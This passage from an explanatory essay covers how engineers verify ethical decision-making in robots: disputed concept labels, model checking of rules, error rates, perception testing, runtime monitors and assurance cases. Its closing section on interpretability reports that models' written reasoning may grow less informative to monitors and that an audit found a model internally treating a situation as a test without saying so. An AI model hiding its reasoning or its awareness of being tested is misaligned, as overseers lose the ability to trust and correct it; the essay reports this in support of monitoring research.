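which means that the computed values reveal nothing about the trait beyond what the true features already reveal. Some information is unavoidable. If 60% of distressed patients are over 65, anyone who learns that a patient is distressed can guess the age group correctly 60% of the time. But if a classifier that also sees the exact values is right 85% of the time, the values are leaking age. Failing to recover the trait is weaker evidence, since a better classifier might succeed.

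### When annotators disagree about the concept

Most of these remedies eventually rely on people to label concepts correctly, but people disagree about the correct label for some moral features. For example, a video might show a nurse holding a patient's wrist while a colleague gives an injection. The patient pulls away at first and then keeps still. Six of ten annotators might label the scene "coercion" and the other four "consent".

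Some annotators may disagree about the facts, such as whether the patient nodded, and a better camera angle could settle that. Others may agree on every fact but disagree about whether giving in counts as consenting. More footage will not resolve that disagreement, and neither will the identifiability theorems, because they assume that each image has one true description. A network trained on the majority's labels learns how the majority uses the word. On this scene, no single answer can match more than 60% of the annotators, so a low score may reflect disagreement about the concept rather than a fault in the network.

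Storing "coercion: 0.6" is ambiguous, because the number could mean a 60% chance that something happened or that 60% of people would call it coercion. A planner that multiplies the number by a harm score treats it as the chance that something happened, whichever was meant. If the layer stored the two values separately, the robot could look for more evidence when it is unsure what happened and refer the question to a person when people would disagree about the word.

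Designers can also ask annotators about less disputed facts, such as whether the patient said no, pulled away or was able to understand the treatment. The hospital can then define coercion in a written rule, like Alcaraz's rules about what counts as stealing. Staff and patients can read and dispute that rule, although McDowell would doubt that any definition covers every case. However, the annotators must label the individual facts. A rule that the injection is coercive if the patient says no or pulls away has the same form as the rule for stopping the car, so 27 mappings fit it if the network learns only from the label "coercion".

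When a single label is unavoidable, the choice of annotators can affect what it is. If patients tend to see coercion where staff see consent, the result of a majority vote depends on how many of each the researchers recruit.

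## Checking the chain from sensor to action

Before a hospital relies on its delivery robot to help people on the floor, it needs evidence for three claims:

- The rules follow from the principles the hospital wants the robot to respect.
- The robot obeys the rules, given the features in its layer.
- The features are true of the corridor.

Each claim can fail while the other two hold, and each needs its own kind of check.

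### Whether the rules are right

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that would have left people in a burning house by following its rules. It used a version of the doctrine of double effect that forbids an action if a bad effect is the means to a good one. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and "lights on" a value of −1, because lights use energy. At night, people could leave only if the lights were on. Having the lights on therefore counted as a bad effect that was the means to safety, and the rules forbade the evacuation.

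The program worked as written. Dennis and Fisher argue that a hospital or homeowner could easily have approved these rules, because each one looks sensible and the problem appears only when they interact. The system's designers could not agree on a remedy, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating energy use as a separate effect of the lights. Energy use would still count as −1, but it would no longer be a means to safety, because it doesn't help anyone see.

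One way to find such errors is to pick situations with an agreed right answer and check the rules in every variation. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) does this for an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. The available sites may include an empty field, an empty road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. These four sites give only 15 possible combinations, so software can check them all. For example, it can check that the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable.

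This method can test only situations that somebody has thought of. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification requires the *semantic gap*. They say it arises because the surroundings are too complex and changeable to describe completely, the system itself is complex and may change as it learns, and it takes over decisions that used to depend on human interpretation and judgement. With machine learning, nobody has to write the behaviour down, but engineers then have to show that the learned behaviour matches the intention, which is just as hard without a specification to compare it with.

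Engineers can narrow the gap by restricting where a system works. Makers of automated cars, for instance, limit them to certain stretches of highway or mapped city districts. A hospital could similarly keep its robot to busy wards, but a passing robot would be most useful to someone who collapses in an empty corridor at night.

### Proving that a robot obeys its rules

The usual way to prove that an agent obeys its ethical principles is *model checking*, in which software explores every state a program can reach and tests whether a logical statement holds in all of them. The 2016 aircraft study applied it to an agent that stores explicit beliefs, goals and plans. If the agent's normal plans fail, a separate route planner proposes new ones and labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate. The agent then picks the plan whose worst violation is least serious.

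An earlier paper on the same agent, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, gives an example in which the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. A higher rank means a more serious violation.

| Route | Concerns at risk | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to itself (1), runway lights (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Damage to itself (1), a member of staff (3) | 3 |
| Continue straight on | An aircraft with people on board (4) | 4 |

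The agent turns left. Dennis and colleagues proved that it always chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan".

Suppose the route planner overlooks the member of staff. The right turn then carries only the label "damage to itself", with rank 1, so the agent turns right, towards the person. It has still obeyed its policy, and the theorem is still true. In the prototype this could not happen by accident, because the programmers wrote the planner's labels by hand for each scenario.

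Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, verified the reasoning of a physical robot. A second robot played a human walking towards a dangerous object, and the first robot could step into its path to make it stop. The first robot simulated each available task and compared the results by a version of Asimov's laws, which put the human's safety first, then the human's orders, then the robot's own safety.

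Write t₂ ≺ t₁ if the robot calculates that task t₂ would keep the human significantly safer than t₁. The property for the first law is

□(B(current(t₁)) → ¬(t₂ ≺ t₁)),

where □ means "always" and B means "the robot believes". If the robot believes that t₁ is its current task, it has not calculated that t₂ would be significantly safer for the human. (The printed formula has the two tasks the other way round, but the explanation beside it gives this meaning.) Similar properties cover the other two laws.

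The model checker gave the robot's decision module every possible result for each comparison. With two tasks, there were 1,192 states, and checking each property took less than a minute. With three tasks, Bremner and colleagues gave up after a week. They then excluded impossible results, such as A being safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A, on the assumption that distances behave as they do in ordinary space. That left 1,708,076 states, and the checker verified each property in 64 to 76 hours.

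Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks enough to check, because the robot generates three possible interception points when it predicts danger. But in the experiments, the robot compared these points with two destinations it already had, which makes five tasks. The result probably extends to five, since the robot compares tasks in pairs, but the model checker did not show this.

The proof also leaves out everything that produced the robot's beliefs. Four cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots and objects, and the researchers specified which object was dangerous. The robot assumed the human would walk in a straight line to one of the objects, so if a real person turned round halfway, the robot could obey every law and still go to the wrong place.

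In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) defend proofs about beliefs because no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can prove what an action will do there. They add that people judge one another the same way, regarding someone as acting safely if they competently make the safest choice they can with the information they have. Such a proof can rule out that a robot knowingly chose a dangerous action, which matters when investigating an accident.

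But the comparison with people is incomplete, because people are also expected to look where they are going. A delivery robot with a cloth over its camera would never believe that anyone was on the floor, so it could drive past every patient lying there and the theorem would still hold.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, also tried to prove something about outcomes. They checked a version of Winfield's consequence engine on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They proved that if the robot believed the first person was in danger and believed it had a safe path to them, it would never believe that person had fallen in. They could not prove that nobody fell in, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the person. Proofs about outcomes hold only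 for the modelled world, and Bremner and colleagues later reported that the probabilities calculated from this grid were very different from those in experiments with physical robots.

Research on these tools continues. For example, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) built a prototype that checks models made of obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions. Better tools of this kind still will not supply the evidence about perception. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) see an advantage in verifying ethical reasoning separately from the accuracy of the components that feed it. They also found that the systems they surveyed either gathered very simple evidence or were given evidence ready-made.

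### How errors reach the decision

Suppose the corridor robot must call staff if five things are true: a person is there, they need help, the need is urgent, nobody is helping already, and they have not refused help. Suppose also that the robot gets each feature right 99% of the time, whatever the truth is. In a real emergency it calls only if it gets all five right. If errors are independent, the probability is

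0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951.

A robot with perfectly verified rules would therefore miss about one emergency in 20.

A single error can cause a false alarm if only one of the five facts is false, but if two are false, it takes two errors. The table shows the expected calls in 10,000 encounters with people, 10 of which are real emergencies. In the last column, errors in "needs help" and "urgent" always occur together, perhaps because both depend on the same estimate of posture.

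| Encounter | Number | Calls if all errors are independent | Calls if the two features fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real emergency | 10 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| One fact is false, such as when a nurse is already helping | 990 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| Help is neither needed nor urgent | 9,000 | 0.9 | 87 |
| Share of calls that are real emergencies | | 48% | 9% |

The shared cause raises the chance that all five features are right from 95.1% to 96.1%, because two errors now happen together instead of separately. It also makes most calls false, because one bad posture estimate can make a visitor tying a shoelace look both hurt and in urgent need. At five minutes each, the 97 false calls would take about eight hours of staff time.

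Overall accuracy is a poor measure when emergencies are this rare, because a robot that never called anyone would make the right decision in 99.9% of these encounters.

Engineers can set a limit on errors without assuming that they are independent. If feature i is wrong with a probability of at most εᵢ, then

P(at least one feature is wrong) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + ε₄ + ε₅.

With a 1% error rate for each feature, the total error rate is at most 5%. If the rules are right and the robot provably obeys them, it decides correctly at least 95% of the time. This calculation combines a proof about rules with a measurement of perception, but the result applies only in conditions where the 1% error rates hold.

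### Testing whether the features are true

In the simplest test, people label a set of scenes and testers compare the robot's features with those labels. To show with 95% confidence that a robot misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, testers need 299 emergencies with no misses, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. At 10 emergencies per 10,000 encounters, collecting them would take about 299,000 encounters. Testers will therefore have to stage most of them, but an actor lying on the floor may not look like a patient who has collapsed.

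An average can also hide poor accuracy in the conditions that matter most. Suppose each feature is always right in good light but right only 80% of the time in dim light, and 5% of the test scenes are dim. Each feature then scores 99% overall. If errors in dim light are independent, all five features are right in dim light only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If half of all real emergencies happen in dim corridors, the robot will respond to about 66% of emergencies instead of 95%. Testers should therefore report results separately for each kind of lighting and for groups of patients whom the detector may recognise less reliably.

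Pairs of scenes that differ in one moral fact are a more demanding test. An actor could lie in the same position twice, once alone and once with a nurse kneeling alongside. The feature "nobody is helping" should change and the others should not. A network that always reports an emergency would be right about half of the images but fail every pair. Checking each feature, not just whether the robot calls, also helps expose reasoning shortcuts. Scenes like those in *NormAct* could then show whether a planner acts on the difference. The method is less useful for consent, because testers would have to put a refusal in speech or in the care record.

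A robot can sometimes check a feature against a source other than its own perception. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a robot that has to choose between people asking for its help. The robot infers some emergencies from its sensors and confirms others externally, for instance by scanning a boarding pass when someone says they are about to miss a flight. A hospital robot could check a staff badge in the same way. Records also contain errors, but problems such as a dirty camera lens don't cause them, so they are less likely to coincide with errors in perception.

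*Conformal prediction* can give a probabilistic guarantee for a feature. Engineers take 99 labelled scenes not used for training. They score each scene as 1 minus the network's probability for the correct label, then sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a new scene, the system lists every label whose score is no higher than the 95th. If the new scene comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions, so the list contains the correct label at least 95% of the time. A list such as "asleep or unconscious" is also a signal for the robot to ask or call for help.

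The guarantee holds on average over all scenes. If one scene in 1,000 is an emergency, the list could omit the correct label in every emergency and still meet the 95% target. Engineers can avoid this by using only emergencies to set the threshold, but they then need enough labelled examples. The guarantee can also fail when the hospital changes its lighting or uniforms, because new scenes then differ from those used to set the threshold.

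### Monitors and fallback actions

Tests before deployment can't cover every later change, so engineers can add a *runtime monitor*, which checks for problems while the robot works. Bremner and colleagues describe a method that produces a monitor from the assumptions used in the proof. If one of those assumptions is false, the monitor detects that the robot is operating in an unverified state.

Other monitors detect unfamiliar input, for example by measuring how much the network's internal values for an image differ from those for its training images. But unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of error. The network may recognise a patient in a carnival costume but miss one under an ordinary hospital blanket.

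A monitor can also check for inconsistency over time. In an example from Burton and colleagues, a network gives a probability of 83% for a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. Since pedestrians do not turn into road signs, a monitor could flag the change. It would not detect the error if the network classified the pedestrian as a road sign in every frame.

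After a warning, the system needs a fallback action. A car with a human driver in reserve can hand over control. Burton and colleagues point out that a car without one needs instructions for every situation, including those where it cannot reach a completely safe state. Caution can be dangerous too. Menon and Alexander note in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* that making a car's detectors more sensitive reduces the risk of missing an object but can make the car brake for "phantom" objects and cause a collision.

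How much harm a fallback does depends on the situation. Stopping may block the people coming to help, and calling a nurse takes that nurse away from other patients. The hospital's principles should therefore apply to fallbacks as they do to any other action. If the camera image is unclear, the robot could slow down, speak to the person and send the image to the nurses' station, which takes less staff time than a visit. If nobody replies within a minute, it could call someone to the corridor. Even this plan depends on perception, because if the robot pulls over to the wall, it must first check that nobody is lying there.

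### Making the case for using the robot

To judge whether all this evidence is enough, safety engineers use an *assurance case*, a structured argument that divides a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. The main claim might be that, on six named wards, the robot calls for help when the duty requires it. A proof could support the claim about obedience, and tests in dim light could support a claim about perception at night. The engineers also have to explain why the evidence applies, for example why the staged falls resemble real ones.

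Menon and Alexander extend this method from safety to ethics. They object that formal verification of a whole self-driving car has historically been considered infeasible and would show only that the car meets its specification. It would not cover mistakes in the specification, later changes in the environment or whether the overall risk is acceptable. An assurance case can cover all of these, and a regulator can question each step.

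They also want the assurance case to state how the designers chose to distribute risk, which a figure for total risk alone would not show. British law requires developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but several designs may meet this standard while exposing different people to risk. An autonomous vehicle driving between a small car and a truck might keep closer to the car, because hitting it would be safer for the vehicle's own passengers. Another might keep closer to the truck, because its occupants are better protected.

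An assurance case depends on a complete list of hazards. Menon and Alexander think developers are relatively likely to miss some while self-driving cars are new, because there is little past experience with them. They also warn that a single fault can affect several systems. The company that wants to sell the robot will often write the case, so the hospital or regulator needs enough expertise to look for missing hazards itself.

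### Reading features out of a trained network

An end-to-end system has no designed layer to check, but its network may still represent morally relevant facts. Engineers can look for them with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as "a person needs help", from the network's internal values. If the probe works on new scenes, the information is present in the network. To find out whether the robot uses it, engineers must change those internal values and see whether the action changes. This second step matters because, in the robot models that reacted internally to videos of household harm, the reaction seemed to have little influence on their movements.

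A complete account of how a network reaches its decisions would be better, but it is not yet possible. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. A Google DeepMind team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes monitors that read internal values more useful, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

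Some newer methods don't need a list of features in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another model's internal activations in words, and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary progress with a simpler method that reads individual concepts from a model's intermediate layers and filters out spurious ones.

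Training rewards the written descriptions for accurate reconstruction, not directly for being true. As with reasoning shortcuts, reconstruction can succeed even if two concepts have swapped names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address this by confirming their findings with independent methods. They also found that the descriptions became more informative as training continued. Their tests used language models, so they do not show how well the method would work on a network that controls a robot.

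Features read out of a network could already serve as a side channel, or trigger a fallback when they indicate that somebody is in danger. They can't yet replace a designed layer that is the sole input to the decision, because the network can act on information that the readout misses. They also take more checking, because engineers have to show that "person needs help" matches what the network represents and that the network's representation matches what is happening in the corridor, whereas they can compare a designed layer with the corridor directly.
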